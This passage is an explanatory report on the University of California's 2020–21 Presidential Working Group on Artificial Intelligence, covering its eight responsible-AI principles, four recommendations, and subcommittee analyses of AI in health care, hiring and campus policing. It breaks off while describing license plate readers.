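# The CITRIS Policy Lab and the University of California's Working Group on Artificial Intelligence

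## The Working Group, its eight principles and its four recommendations

The University of California Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence was a panel of 32 faculty and staff who met monthly from August 2020 to August 2021. Their task was to advise the University of California (UC) on the artificial intelligence (AI) it uses in its own operations, such as software that flags urgent chest X-rays, searches for job candidates, reads license plates or answers applicants' questions. The University of California (2021) published the panel's final report, *Recommendations to Guide the University of California's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, that October. The report proposed eight principles, the UC Responsible AI Principles, and four recommendations for putting them into practice. According to UC, its president, Michael Drake, adopted them on October 6, 2021.

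UC is a public university system with ten campuses, a central administration called the UC Office of the President (UCOP) and a governing board, the Regents. It also has its own police departments and six academic health centers, which provided about 8.1 million outpatient visits in the 2019–20 fiscal year. When the Working Group wrote the 2021 report, UC had more than 185,000 employees and had just received 250,000 undergraduate applications in a single cycle. (The University of California's *About UC* now lists 266,800 faculty and staff, though the two totals may not cover the same people.) Software that UC buys for one office can therefore affect patients, job seekers or teenagers who have never been to a campus.

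The CITRIS Policy Lab is a technology policy group headquartered at UC Berkeley. It is part of the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society (CITRIS), a UC research institute that spans the Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz campuses. Brandie Nonnecke, a specialist in telecommunications and internet policy, became the lab's first director in late 2018. In a profile of Nonnecke for UC Berkeley, Karen Vo wrote that the lab recruited experts from the four campuses to help draft bills and brief state and federal lawmakers. The lab also kept a database of federal and Californian AI legislation, which it updated monthly. Nonnecke has since moved to the policy organization Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Tech Policy Press' *Brandie Nonnecke* lists her as its senior director of policy.

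### Formation and membership

Drake and his predecessor as president, Janet Napolitano, formed the Working Group. According to Karen Altridge of the UC Newsroom, UC's Office of Ethics, Compliance and Audit Services and the CITRIS Policy Lab launched it. Altridge dated its formation to early 2020, while the Working Group dated its launch to August of that year.

UC set up the Working Group partly for financial reasons and partly for legal ones. Nonnecke wrote in *UC Develops Principles to Guide Use of AI*, an article for UC's technology staff, that tight budgets and thin staffing were pushing public universities toward AI, and that badly planned tools could do disproportionate harm. Alexander Bustamante, UC's chief compliance and audit officer, presented the group's results to the governing board in November 2021 and said UC had created it to deal with compliance and ethical concerns and with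 regulation that might reach higher education, according to the minutes of the University of California Regents (2021).

Bustamante, Stuart Russell and Nonnecke co-chaired the Working Group. Bustamante had earlier served as inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Department, where he examined its use of software to predict where crime would occur. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

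The other 29 members worked in four subcommittees, on health, human resources, policing and student experience. The Working Group chose these areas because it judged that AI posed a high risk to individual rights in each. Members included computer scientists, lawyers, a bioethicist, an anthropologist and the chair of the Academic Senate, through which faculty help govern the university. At least eleven of the 32 members held posts at Berkeley and three at San Diego, while each of the other eight campuses had one. Most of the rest worked in UC's central administration. No students were members, although the group interviewed students.

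Nonnecke co-chaired the group. The acknowledgments on the University of California's *Presidential Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) page credit her and the lab's research assistants Shalin Brahmbhatt and Gurbir Singh with leading the writing and design of the report. The human resources chapter also cites her presentation on fair AI in hiring. The acknowledgments do not credit anyone with drafting the eight principles, and the subcommittees did the research in their own areas, so it would be wrong to treat the whole text as hers.

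Drake charged the group with finding ways to apply a set of ethical principles to UC's AI, recommending standards for looking after UC data that might go into AI systems, and laying the foundation for "a permanent council" to continue the work. By October 2021, the plan had changed from a single council to one on each campus, with UCOP coordinating them. The timetable also slipped. Altridge had reported that the principles would appear in January 2021, before the full report, but the Working Group was still urging UC to adopt them when the report came out in October.

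The Working Group's remit did not include academic research on AI. A Berkeley laboratory that builds a new image classifier does not have to satisfy the eight principles merely because it belongs to UC. The Working Group made one exception in a footnote. Research may fall under the guidance if it informs the development or use of a tool that UC employs in its services. The guidance would therefore apply to the classifier if a UC clinic began using it.

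### What the group had to go on

The members reviewed the literature on AI governance, interviewed dozens of experts and stakeholders across UC, and surveyed the campuses' chief information officers and chief technology officers. Officers from seven campuses (Berkeley, Los Angeles, Merced, Riverside, Santa Barbara, Santa Cruz and San Diego), two health systems (UCLA Health and UC San Diego Health) and UCOP completed the survey. Those from the Davis, Irvine and San Francisco campuses and four of UC's six academic health centers did not. The health subcommittee partly made up for this by consulting members of health data groups at those three campuses.

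The survey is weak evidence for any numerical claim. The Working Group said that the survey was not formal research and that no institutional review board, a committee that vets studies of people, had reviewed it. The group also published few figures from it. It described concern about bias and discrimination as "overwhelming" but did not report how many officers expressed that concern or how the questions were worded. Nobody could use the results to estimate how many AI-enabled tools UC had in 2021, or what share of them had caused trouble. The survey may also have missed some tools because it asked technology chiefs, who are likely to know most about the systems their own offices bought or approved and least about a program that a single department adopted on its own.

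The survey is good enough for the narrower purpose of showing what the people responsible for technology at most campuses worried about and wanted. They wanted systemwide guidance on finding and judging the risks of AI, with room for each campus to follow its own policies and norms. The interviews had similar findings, and both pointed to procurement, UC's process for choosing and buying products from outside vendors.

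Most of the AI-enabled tools in UC's operations came from such vendors. UC's staff often could not inspect the tools, so the best time to ask questions was before buying, when a vendor that wanted the contract had a reason to answer. UC already had purchasing rules for technology, but they mainly covered data privacy and security, and a product can keep students' data safe and still treat them unfairly. The Working Group argued that AI raised further problems because of its speed, scale and opacity, and the limited human oversight that may come with it. Nonnecke told Carolyn McMillan of the UC Newsroom that universities often bought and deployed these tools ad hoc, with no systematic way of gauging their fairness, accuracy and reliability.

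Buyers may not notice that they are buying AI. An office that renews its scheduling software, for example, may also acquire a predictive model. Justin Sullivan, UC's head of strategic sourcing, raised the problem of AI embedded in other products when he spoke to the Working Group in June 2021.

### The eight principles

The Working Group distinguished an AI system from an AI-enabled tool. An AI system makes recommendations, predictions or decisions toward some objective. An AI-enabled tool is that system used in a particular setting, such as a chatbot that a campus uses to answer admissions questions. The principles apply to tools, which makes sense because the same language software can have more serious consequences in a counseling service than on a parking website.

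In practical terms, the 2021 report has UC do the following:

1. Appropriateness: weigh a tool's benefits and risks, and the needs of the people it would affect, and then decide whether to apply AI to the job or prohibit it.
2. Transparency: tell people when a tool is in use, explain its methods as far as possible, and give them the means to understand a result, challenge it and obtain a remedy for harm.
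3. Accuracy, reliability and safety: establish that the tool works for the use UC has in mind, and keep verifying that it is safe and secure for as long as it stays in service. A good demonstration on the day of sale is not enough.
4. Fairness and non-discrimination: test the tool for bias, and have procedures in place to find discrimination, reduce it and put it right before anyone complains.
5. Privacy and security: choose designs that give people and their personal data the most protection.
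6. Human values: use AI in ways that support human agency, dignity and rights, and check any use that could violate rights against civil rights law and human rights principles.
7. Shared benefit and prosperity: make tools inclusive, and ask who gains from them socially, economically and environmentally.
8. Accountability: answer for UC's own development and use of AI in its services, by the standard of the other seven.

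Most of the ideas in UC's principles were already common by 2021. The Working Group counted at least 170 existing sets of AI principles, using an inventory by the research organization AlgorithmWatch, and took its list of recurring themes from a 2020 Harvard review by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues. UC's principles on transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability repeat four of those themes almost by name. The human values principle repeats a fifth and touches on a sixth, human control, by mentioning human agency. Accuracy and shared benefit do not appear as themes in the Working Group's summary, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's 2019 principles contain versions of both. One theme, the professional responsibility of the people who build AI, has no principle of its own, perhaps because UC mostly buys AI rather than building it.

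The first principle, appropriateness, requires UC to ask at the start whether a job needs AI at all, and UC can decide that a use is prohibited. The other principles mainly describe how a tool should behave once somebody has decided to have it, so a vendor can meet all of them, at least on paper, without considering whether AI was needed. The health subcommittee wrote that low-tech or no-tech solutions are often a better fit, and the policing subcommittee asked for a three-year moratorium on facial recognition.

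The Working Group did not, however, list forbidden uses under the principle or say how much risk is too much. Other principles leave similar gaps. UC need only explain a tool's methods "to the extent possible", and the methods of a large neural network may be only partly explainable. The fairness principle does not define fairness, and the Working Group conceded in a footnote that the values of programmers and implementers shape how anyone defines it. Under the eighth principle, UC "should be held accountable", but the principle does not specify by whom. Such gaps are normal in a statement of principles, but they mean that most of the practical effect had to come from the recommendations.

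### The four recommendations

The first recommendation was to build the principles into how UC buys, develops, deploys and monitors AI, beginning with systemwide procurement policy. The Working Group wanted procurement officers trained to recognize AI, know its risks and know what to do about them, through a program modeled on one that US senators had proposed for federal buyers. It also recommended that faculty and staff tell their campus's council about any AI tools they use or plan to use that don't go through procurement, such as free services or programs written in-house.

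The second recommendation was for each campus to set up one of these councils, with faculty, staff and student members. The council would advise on AI-enabled tools, educate the campus's decision-makers, and make sure the campus had standards for handling UC data that might be used in an AI system, including data that UC shares with outside companies. To avoid duplicating existing committees on data governance and information security, the Working Group told the councils to draw on those committees' people and expertise. Each council would elect one or two representatives to attend regular joint meetings with UCOP. The arrangement is a compromise between what the survey respondents wanted from the center and the freedom they wanted to keep. Its drawback is that the ten councils can reach different judgments about the same product.

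A shared risk and impact assessment, the third recommendation, was meant to limit that. The Working Group observed that existing assessments, although they vary, typically look at five features of a possible harm:

- its nature
- its scale
- how long it would last
- whether anyone could reverse it
- how likely it is

The assessors combine these into a level of risk to individual rights, for example low, moderate, high or existential, and match the precautions to the level. In most such schemes, a tool that poses more than moderate risk needs a thorough review and a plan for reducing the risk. The Working Group cited the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which the Canadian government uses for its own systems, as one source of lessons. It wanted UC to assess a tool when buying it and again while using it, since a model that was accurate for one year's applicants may not be accurate for the next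 year's.

The Working Group did not write the assessment. It left the risk levels and thresholds for the councils to help work out with representatives from legal, compliance, procurement and technology offices, and with faculty and students. "Greater than moderate risk" therefore had no fixed meaning at UC in October 2021. The group expected to find tools with this level of risk in areas including human resources, health, policing, and student services such as remote proctoring and grading.

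The fourth recommendation was a public AI database. Each campus would keep its own, with the same structure and data points as far as practicable, so that people could compare campuses. The Working Group suggested that an entry cover

- what the tool is and who developed it
- its intended uses, limitations and risks
- the steps UC has taken to reduce those risks
- the algorithms and training data, when possible
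- where a person can give feedback or contest a decision

It took the idea partly from industry, where IBM's "FactSheets" and Google's "Model Cards" already gave developers a standard form for describing a model. The qualifier on algorithms and training data matters because vendors often treat both as trade secrets, and most of UC's tools came from vendors.

Under the full text of the recommendation, the database has to include only tools that pose greater than moderate risk, and McMillan quoted Nonnecke as saying the same. But in her article for UC's technology staff, Nonnecke gave the threshold as "greater than minimal risk". This may have been a slip, but that threshold would also include every tool of moderate risk, probably making the database much larger. The policing and student experience subcommittees wanted broader inventories of the tools in their own areas.

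The recommendations depend on one another, so their order matters. UC cannot set a rule for what goes in the database until the assessment has risk levels, and setting those levels requires the councils. A campus that skipped those steps could still train its procurement officers to apply the principles, but the officers would have no agreed way to tell a trivial tool from a dangerous one.

### One tool through the process: an illustration

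Suppose a company sells GrantRank, a fictional program that reads students' requests for emergency housing money and ranks them by predicted need. A campus aid office with two overworked staff members wants to buy it.

A procurement officer receives the office's request and, as she was trained to do, asks what data the company used to build the ranking, how accurate it has been elsewhere and whether anyone has tested it for bias. She also brings in the campus council, which considers appropriateness first. If the real problem is a shortage of staff in September, a temporary worker might solve it without AI, and the matter could end there.

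If the office still has a case, the assessment comes next. A wrong ranking could leave a student without a place to live, which is a grave harm. Such mistakes could affect several hundred students a year. The loss of housing might last only weeks, but a student who drops out because of it may never come back. The company trained its model at private colleges in other states, which is good reason to expect mistakes about UC's students. The council rates GrantRank as high risk, which is above moderate.

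That rating leads to the thorough review and an entry in the public database. In the review, the council might ask for a trial on past requests, with the results broken down by group, and might insist that a staff member read every request that GrantRank ranks low. It might also want the contract to require the company to recheck the model each year. In the database, a student who did not get a grant could find out that software had ranked her request, what its known weaknesses are and how to contest the outcome. If the company refuses to reveal its training data, the entry can go ahead without the data, since the Working Group asked for it only "when possible", but the council has to decide whether it can vouch for a tool it cannot examine. The four recommendations do not specify whether the council could block the purchase or only advise against it.

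Suppose the same company also offers a chatbot that tells students when the aid office is open. The eight principles still apply, so the campus should tell students that they are talking to a machine and check that it gives the right hours. If it gives the wrong hours, a student may walk across campus and find the office closed. The council rates the risk as low, and the campus starts using the chatbot without a thorough review or a public entry.

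## Health care and human resources

The health subcommittee applied the principles to three tools from UC San Diego, UCLA and UC San Francisco. The human resources subcommittee considered types of use rather than particular products because UC was only starting to use AI in hiring.

In 2021, the health subcommittee saw AI in medicine as promising but limited. It wrote that most clinical tools helped professionals with very narrow tasks, and that fully automated care was distant and might never be appropriate. It also cited a review of 62 studies of AI for diagnosing COVID-19, which found none of them usable in practice. Those judgments were about the technology of the time, but the problems with the scheduling tool and the risk models below are less dated, because they came from what people chose to predict with the software and how they used the predictions.

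### Missed appointments at UC San Diego

When a patient misses an appointment, the doctor may sit idle and someone else loses a chance to be seen. In 2020, UC San Diego Health's Enterprise AI committee discussed an algorithm, available through its electronic health record system, that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. Schedulers could use its predictions to book a second patient into the same slot.

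Double-booking patients who are predicted to miss appointments could make poorer patients wait longer. Suppose a patient has missed several appointments because her bus ran late or her employer would not let her leave. The algorithm uses data on the missed appointments but not the reasons, and predicts a 40% chance that she will miss the next one. The clinic books another patient with the same predicted risk into her slot. If the predictions are right and the two patients' attendance is unrelated, both will turn up 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the doctor will have to see two people in the time meant for one. A patient with a car and a flexible job keeps a slot to himself. If the long wait costs the first patient an hour's pay, she may skip her next visit, and her predicted risk will rise again.

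Samorani described the same mechanism for race in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*. If the patients with the highest predicted risk belong mostly to one demographic group, that group gets a disproportionate share of the overbooked slots, where patients wait longer.

UC San Diego tested the model on existing patient data and confirmed that it would double-book low-resourced and marginalized patients more often than others. The committee then met to discuss how to reduce the harm if the health system adopted the model. In the 2021 report, the University of California published no figures from the test and did not say whether the clinics ever used the tool. The test showed whose slots the clinic would double-book, but nobody measured how long patients actually waited.

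Researchers at UC San Francisco ran into a similar problem with a tool for predicting missed appointments in the health record software of Epic, a large vendor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*. Epic's model used ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, among other things. The researchers rebuilt it without personal characteristics, but realized that this would not be enough, since a history of missed appointments can itself reflect a job with no time off. They therefore used the predictions only for measures that would help the patient. In the 12 clinics that adopted the revised approach, no-show rates were on average 9% lower than a year earlier, though other changes over that year may explain some of the drop.

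Phone calls had a larger effect at MetroHealth, a health system outside UC. In a 2022 trial, its schedulers called patients and offered a telehealth visit or transportation to those who expected trouble getting to their appointments. TechTarget reported that no-show rates were 36% lower among Black patients who received calls than among those who did not. The UC health subcommittee had similarly suggested in 2021 that staff could find out whether patients who miss appointments need help keeping them.

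### UCLA's risk model

UCLA Health began building its Population Risk Model in late 2018. The model estimates which primary care patients are likely to need a hospital admission or an emergency visit in the next 12 months, so that staff can reach them beforehand. UCLA ran it on 400,000 patients, and it flagged about 6,000, or 1.5%. Nurses, social workers and care coordinators received a new list every quarter and contacted the patients to coordinate their care and deal with problems such as transportation. Doctors could add patients whom the model had missed.

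No database directly records unmet health needs, so the designers had to choose a measurable substitute. They wanted an outcome that was clinically significant and preventable, with enough warning for staff to act. Many similar models predicted the cost of a patient's care instead. In October 2019, eight months after the first UCLA clinics began using the model, a study showed how predicting cost could put Black patients at a disadvantage. The Working Group later described UCLA's choice as consistent with the study's findings.

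*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for extra care. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs, and the hospital automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for its program. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor, later advised the UC health subcommittee.

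The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attributed the difference to unequal access to care and to patients' dealings with the health system. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. In a simulated program without this gap in health, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

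Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They compared the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost of care | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

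UCLA's choice is closest to the middle row, although UCLA predicted visits, not their cost. One likely reason for the improvement over total cost is that Black patients at the hospital made fewer outpatient visits than White patients but more emergency visits. Someone who gets little routine care can have low total costs and still appear in the emergency records. The last row suggests that predicting illness directly might have improved the results more.

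UCLA checked its model for bias, and the Working Group reported, without giving numbers, that UCLA's choice of outcome "greatly reduced or perhaps even eliminated" the problem that Obermeyer's team had found. The Working Group also overstated the earlier result by writing that dropping cost had eliminated the racial bias in the commercial algorithm. Obermeyer's team reported an 84% reduction after working with the manufacturer, and their revised target still combined cost with health.

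The health subcommittee warned that removing cost from a model does not guarantee fair treatment, because other variables may be correlated with cost and reintroduce the same bias. It linked this to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model will be fair if it never sees the sensitive variable. The commercial algorithm is a counterexample, since it was biased even though it did not use race. UCLA's model draws on patients' past use of care, and patients who could rarely get to a doctor have little on record. The subcommittee asked for periodic reviews for this reason.

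#### Did it keep people out of the hospital?

The evidence was still preliminary in 2021, when the Working Group reported a downward trend in admissions and emergency visits that was "potentially" statistically significant. Raldow and colleagues published a fuller evaluation in 2024, *Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions*.

The study used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of clinics start a program at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. UCLA's 48 clinics formed four groups. Three started between February 2019 and January 2020, and the fourth, which started in July 2020, was the comparison throughout. The main analysis covered 3,007 patients in the two higher risk tiers. Nurses and social workers managed care for those at highest risk, and administrative coordinators supported the others.

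Potentially preventable hospital admissions fell by 27% when the program began (95% confidence interval, 6% to 44%), but did not then fall any faster than at the comparison clinics. Potentially preventable emergency visits showed no significant drop. Total admissions fell by 19% and total emergency visits by 15%, but both confidence intervals narrowly included zero. The paper's discussion section calls these last two reductions significant, which contradicts the paper's results.

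The finding on preventable admissions is encouraging and much better evidence than UC had in 2021, but it has several weaknesses. "Potentially preventable" meant essentially any admission unrelated to trauma or obstetrics, and many of those are unavoidable. There were only four groups of clinics, so differences between neighborhoods could have affected the results, and the pandemic began two months after the third group started. The researchers also tested the model and the care team together, so the results don't show whether the model chose patients better than doctors would have, or whether the same staff would have done as well with a simpler list. The article has no results by race, so it does not show whether UCLA's model avoids the bias that Obermeyer's team found in the cost-based model.

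UCLA has since rebuilt the model. According to UC Tech News' *The Population Risk Model Redesign Project Team Wins the Silver AI Impact*, the new version has run monthly since July 2024, and automatic checks have replaced most of the manual ones. In October 2024, UCLA's Health AI Council reviewed the model's impact, use of data, accountability and bias, rated it low risk in all four areas and voted to keep it unchanged. The team had prepared an analysis of bias across subgroups and a "model facts label", a short standard description that the health subcommittee had suggested in 2021. UC Tech News did not report the results of the bias analysis.

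The low rating is a little surprising because the health subcommittee had listed sorting patients by risk with deep learning, along with cancer detection, among its examples of more consequential AI. UCLA's original model also sorted patients by risk, though it used gradient-boosted trees rather than deep learning. The council may have reasoned that the worst outcome is a missed offer of extra help, and that doctors can still refer patients themselves. That argument is fair for an individual patient, but weaker if the model misses one group of patients more often than others.

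UC Davis has a similar model called BE-FAIR (Bias-reduction and Equity Framework for Assessing, Implementing, and Redesigning). UC Davis Health (2025) described it as a way to find patients who need care management before they end up in the emergency department.

### The chest X-ray tool

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, can kill a patient before a radiologist reads the X-ray. UC San Francisco researchers and GE Healthcare built Critical Care Suite to shorten the wait. The software runs on a portable X-ray machine, checks image quality and flags images that may show a collapsed lung so that a radiologist can read them first. Its developers later added a feature that checks the position of breathing tubes.

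The researchers trained the algorithm on thousands of anonymized X-rays and validated it on thousands more. UCSF's *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Reads Chest X-Rays Approved by FDA* gave its accuracy as more than 96%, and the Working Group repeated the figure. In GE's own tests, however, the tool missed more than four in every hundred collapsed lungs.

GE's August 2019 summary for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), republished by the medical software firm Innolitics, describes a test of the tool on 804 X-rays, 376 of which showed a collapsed lung. The tool flagged 84.3% of the collapsed lungs (its sensitivity) and missed about 59. It caught 96.3% of large collapses but only 75% of small ones. It correctly left 93.5% of the other X-rays unflagged (its specificity) and raised about 28 false alarms. Overall, it classified about 89% of the images correctly.

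The 96% may instead refer to the "area under the curve," which GE also reported as 0.96. This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung than to one without. It is useful for judging how well a model ranks images, but it does not give the number of patients the tool will miss at the setting a hospital uses. UCSF's validation used other images, so the match could be a coincidence.

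Even if the 96% accuracy figure were correct, it would not account for how common the condition is. Nearly half of GE's test images showed a collapsed lung, far more than a hospital would normally see. If 20 in every 1,000 X-rays showed one, then by GE's figures the tool would catch about 17, miss three, and flag about 64 patients without the condition. Only about one flag in five would be correct. A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate but would miss every collapsed lung.

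A radiologist still reads every image the tool screens, so a miss mainly means the patient isn't moved to the front of the queue, and a false alarm takes up a few minutes. The FDA cleared the software only for notification, and GE warns in its summary against relying on it alone for a diagnosis. The clearance meant the FDA considered it substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, which is a lower standard than proof that patients do better. The 2021 report has no data on whether patients got treatment sooner and no separate results for different groups of patients, although it mentions tests on X-rays from around the world.

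The FDA cleared version 2.1 of GE's software in May 2023, this time as an aid to detection and diagnosis. The algorithm's sensitivity on its own was still 84.3%, according to the summary on Innolitics, but GE had now also tested it with human readers. MedTech Dive reported that when ten readers looked at 400 images with the algorithm's help, their sensitivity rose by 16.3% and their specificity by 12.4%. The FDA has also cleared an algorithm that checks the position of feeding tubes, after an application dated October 2025.

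### What the health subcommittee recommended

The subcommittee made seven recommendations for UC's health system:

1. Assess the risks and impact of each tool, with stricter review where people's health, safety or rights are at stake. UC should drop any use whose risk is unacceptable.
2. Document which tools UC uses, where and why, what data went into them and what their weaknesses are. The records should also show whether outside companies use UC patients' data to train AI.
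3. Have people review and test tools throughout their use, counting false positives and false negatives and checking the effects on different communities.
4. Ask patients, staff and others for their views while a significant project is still in design and again after it is in use, and give patients a way to challenge results.
5. Train staff, and pay for the expertise needed to evaluate tools properly.
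6. Write guidelines for buying health AI, including limits on unacceptable uses and ways to handle AI embedded in other products. FDA review can count as evidence.
7. Study the benefits and harms further, including over-reliance on digital platforms and the role of the profit motive in UC's own AI.

Given these cases, the third recommendation is probably the most useful. It would have required UC to publish, or at least collect, the kind of figures missing from all three cases: who waits, who gets extra care, and which patients' collapsed lungs the software misses.

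### Recruitment

The human resources subcommittee considered both AI and robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows rules written by people to do tasks such as copying records from one system to another. In 2021 RPA was spreading quickly in human resources, and the subcommittee expected AI to follow.

Some recruiting at UC already used AI to search sites such as LinkedIn for people who met a job's minimum qualifications. The subcommittee learned of this in an interview with a specialist at Berkeley's business school, and saw "enormous positive potential but also enormous risk". A search tool may find good candidates whom recruiters would overlook, but it may also favor graduates of elite universities, or miss people who stay off social media for privacy or lack reliable internet access. The subcommittee found little trustworthy evidence either way, because most studies of the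 effects on underrepresented candidates were small and statistically weak.

It suggested that UC could adjust algorithms to prioritize underrepresented candidates, or at least not disadvantage them. The first option is legally risky. A footnote warned that UC's efforts to counter bias must comply with federal law and with Proposition 209, which bars California's public employers from giving preferential treatment based on race or sex.

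The subcommittee generally wanted UC to use AI for routine tasks, such as removing names and other identifying details from résumés, and not to judge candidates. It worried about what it called the "eugenics of automation", in which software infers a trait such as dependability from a person's physical characteristics. Anonymizing a résumé leaves the judgment to a person and may remove some of that person's bias. It is also easier to check than scoring, because anyone can see whether a name is still there but not whether a dependability score is right. The subcommittee noted that anonymizing can work against diversity, presumably because it may hide obstacles a candidate has overcome.

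Transparency was harder in hiring than in health care. If UC disclosed that its software looked for certain phrases, applicants could add those phrases to their profiles whether or not they had the skills. This would favor applicants who understood the technology over equally qualified people who had never heard of the software. The subcommittee therefore wanted UC to tell candidates when and how it used AI, but to withhold details that would make the software easy to game. It acknowledged that public records requests might force UC to release some of those details anyway. It also wanted UC to collect only information relevant to the job, tell candidates about it and delete it when it was no longer needed.

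California's Civil Rights Council has since issued rules that apply employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. The rules took effect on October 1, 2025. The underlying statute, the Fair Employment and Housing Act, covers public employers, including UC.

### Automated work and pay

Automation can make a job better or worse, depending on which tasks it takes away. The subcommittee gave a modest example of a benefit, in which the consulting firm EY helped a large public university system in the US automate the matching of files between two human resources systems, saving about 20 hours of work a month. Few people would miss that task, but if software takes over work that an employee enjoys or considers the core of her job, she may become less satisfied and worry about being replaced.

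The subcommittee asked what UC would owe to faculty and staff who lost their work to automation, including whether it should retrain them, but did not answer. It also noted that giving a union member's work to software might count as "contracting out", which would make it subject to the specific outsourcing requirements in UC's union contracts. The subcommittee told UC's leaders to clarify this and to work with the unions on how automation would affect their contracts.

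The subcommittee was more skeptical of AI for pay than for recruitment. Software can compare the pay of people in similar jobs and find gaps by sex or race that a manager has missed. But if UC has underpaid women in a job for years and trains a model on those salaries to recommend new ones, the model will tend to recommend low pay for the next woman UC hires. The subcommittee wrote that AI had rarely eliminated pay gaps, and it advised UC to run a pilot first and regularly check the results against human assessments. Any such tool would also have to comply with a California law, in force since 2018, that bars employers from asking applicants about their past salaries.

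### What the human resources subcommittee recommended

The subcommittee made four recommendations. Employees should have a say from the moment UC considers automating a task until after the tool is in use, and their representatives should include faculty, student workers, and both union and non-union staff. UC should also set up a website or similar channel where employees can learn about AI tools and comment on them, and some of the information should be public.

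The most demanding recommendation was a formal review of each potential new use of AI, which could resemble an institutional review board's review of research on people. The campus-level councils would run these reviews and could limit them to tools that might affect someone's rights. A vendor might have to disclose some of how its algorithm works, what data it was trained on and what the vendor had done to prevent discrimination. The subcommittee wanted the councils to consult lawyers, technical experts, disability offices, the Academic Senate and several other groups. Consulting so many groups could slow the reviews, which is a good reason to exempt trivial tools.

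Finally, the subcommittee wanted more research, starting with a check of every current or planned use of AI in human resources against the eight principles. The councils would then go through UC's personnel policies, union agreements and purchasing contracts. The subcommittee wanted the contracts to require vendors to review their AI periodically and correct any bias or harm.

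## Policing and student services

The policing subcommittee asked UC to suspend facial recognition, stop using social media data and limit license plate readers. The student experience subcommittee was much more open to UC using AI, and even advised considering it for admissions decisions, provided that it saved work and counteracted human bias.

The two groups dealt with different risks. Police surveillance covers many people who are not suspected of anything and get little in return, whereas a student who asks a chatbot about a housing deadline gets an answer. Admissions is a harder case, because an applicant can lose her place because of a bad model. The European Union's draft AI law, which the University of California cited in its 2021 report, classed AI for admissions and for assessing students as high risk.

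### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software usually finds a face in an image (detection), turns it into a set of numbers (analysis) and compares those numbers with the ones for faces in a database (matching). Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Requiring less similarity finds more of the right people but also produces more false matches.

Police can use the software to identify a suspect, clear an innocent person or notice someone who has been told to stay off campus. The 2021 report says that software from the nonprofit Thorn has helped identify more than 17,000 child victims of trafficking, citing Thorn's own website. Rustom Kanga, who was selling the technology and whose company oversaw a pilot at the University of San Francisco, told Fortune in 2020 that it was better than human guards at spotting known dangerous people.

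The main technical objection is that the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. In 2019, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology found that some algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for White faces. Those figures are for one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photos show the same person. Police usually compare one face with many, so small error rates add up. If an algorithm wrongly matches one pair of photos in 100,000 for one group and one in 10,000 for another, a search of 50,000 mugshots would produce an average of 0.5 false matches for a person from the first group and five for a person from the second.

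UCLA considered facial recognition in 2019, while it was drafting a policy to centralize data from about 3,000 security cameras. Supporters thought it could detect people under orders to stay away. Students objected during a comment period that June and at a town hall the following January, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *UCLA Drops Plan to Use Facial Recognition Technology on Campus* (2020). UCLA abandoned the idea in February 2020. Michael Beck, its administrative vice chancellor, wrote that the benefits were "vastly outweighed by the concerns of the campus community".

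The digital rights group Fight for the Future was about to publish its own test. As VICE reported, the group used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare more than 400 public photos of UCLA athletes and faculty with a mugshot database. The software wrongly matched 58 of the photos, or about one in seven. The test shows how easily an innocent person can match a mugshot, but not how often an officer would act on the match. The total also doesn't measure racial bias, which would require an error rate for each racial group.

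UCLA had debated its plan in public, but a campus police representative told the policing subcommittee that UC San Diego had already experimented with facial recognition and with identifying people by traits such as their gait. The campus appeared to have no formal protocol for deciding whether a new technology was suitable or for reviewing those already in use.

The subcommittee recommended a three-year moratorium on facial recognition in all UC policing. It also wanted to ban individual officers and departments from using the software on their own, since anyone can download some versions. Investigators elsewhere had reportedly not told their supervisors that they were using Clearview AI, which searches billions of images copied from social media. If UC adopted facial recognition, the subcommittee wanted independent evaluators to test it in real conditions.

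California already had a three-year moratorium, AB 1215, but it was much narrower, covering police body cameras and their footage. The policing chapter at one point wrongly describes the law as a moratorium on police facial recognition in general. AB 1215 would not have stopped UCLA's plan, which involved fixed security cameras.

AB 1215 took effect in January 2020 and lapsed three years later. In February 2023, Assembly Member Wilson introduced *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2023) in the California Legislature to continue the moratorium. According to a California State Assembly document, the argument for the bill was that body cameras, which were supposed to hold police accountable, could instead become a way to watch everyone an officer meets.

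It is less clear whether UC police ever had to follow UC's own proposed moratorium. McMillan reported that Drake adopted the group's advice, but the moratorium was a proposal within the policing chapter and not one of the four main recommendations, so the adoption may not have covered it.

### License plate readers

An automated license plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate to text and usually stores it with the time and location. The system can compare the plate with a "hot list" of stolen or wanted vehicles. Months of stored readings from several cameras can show where a driver goes and when.

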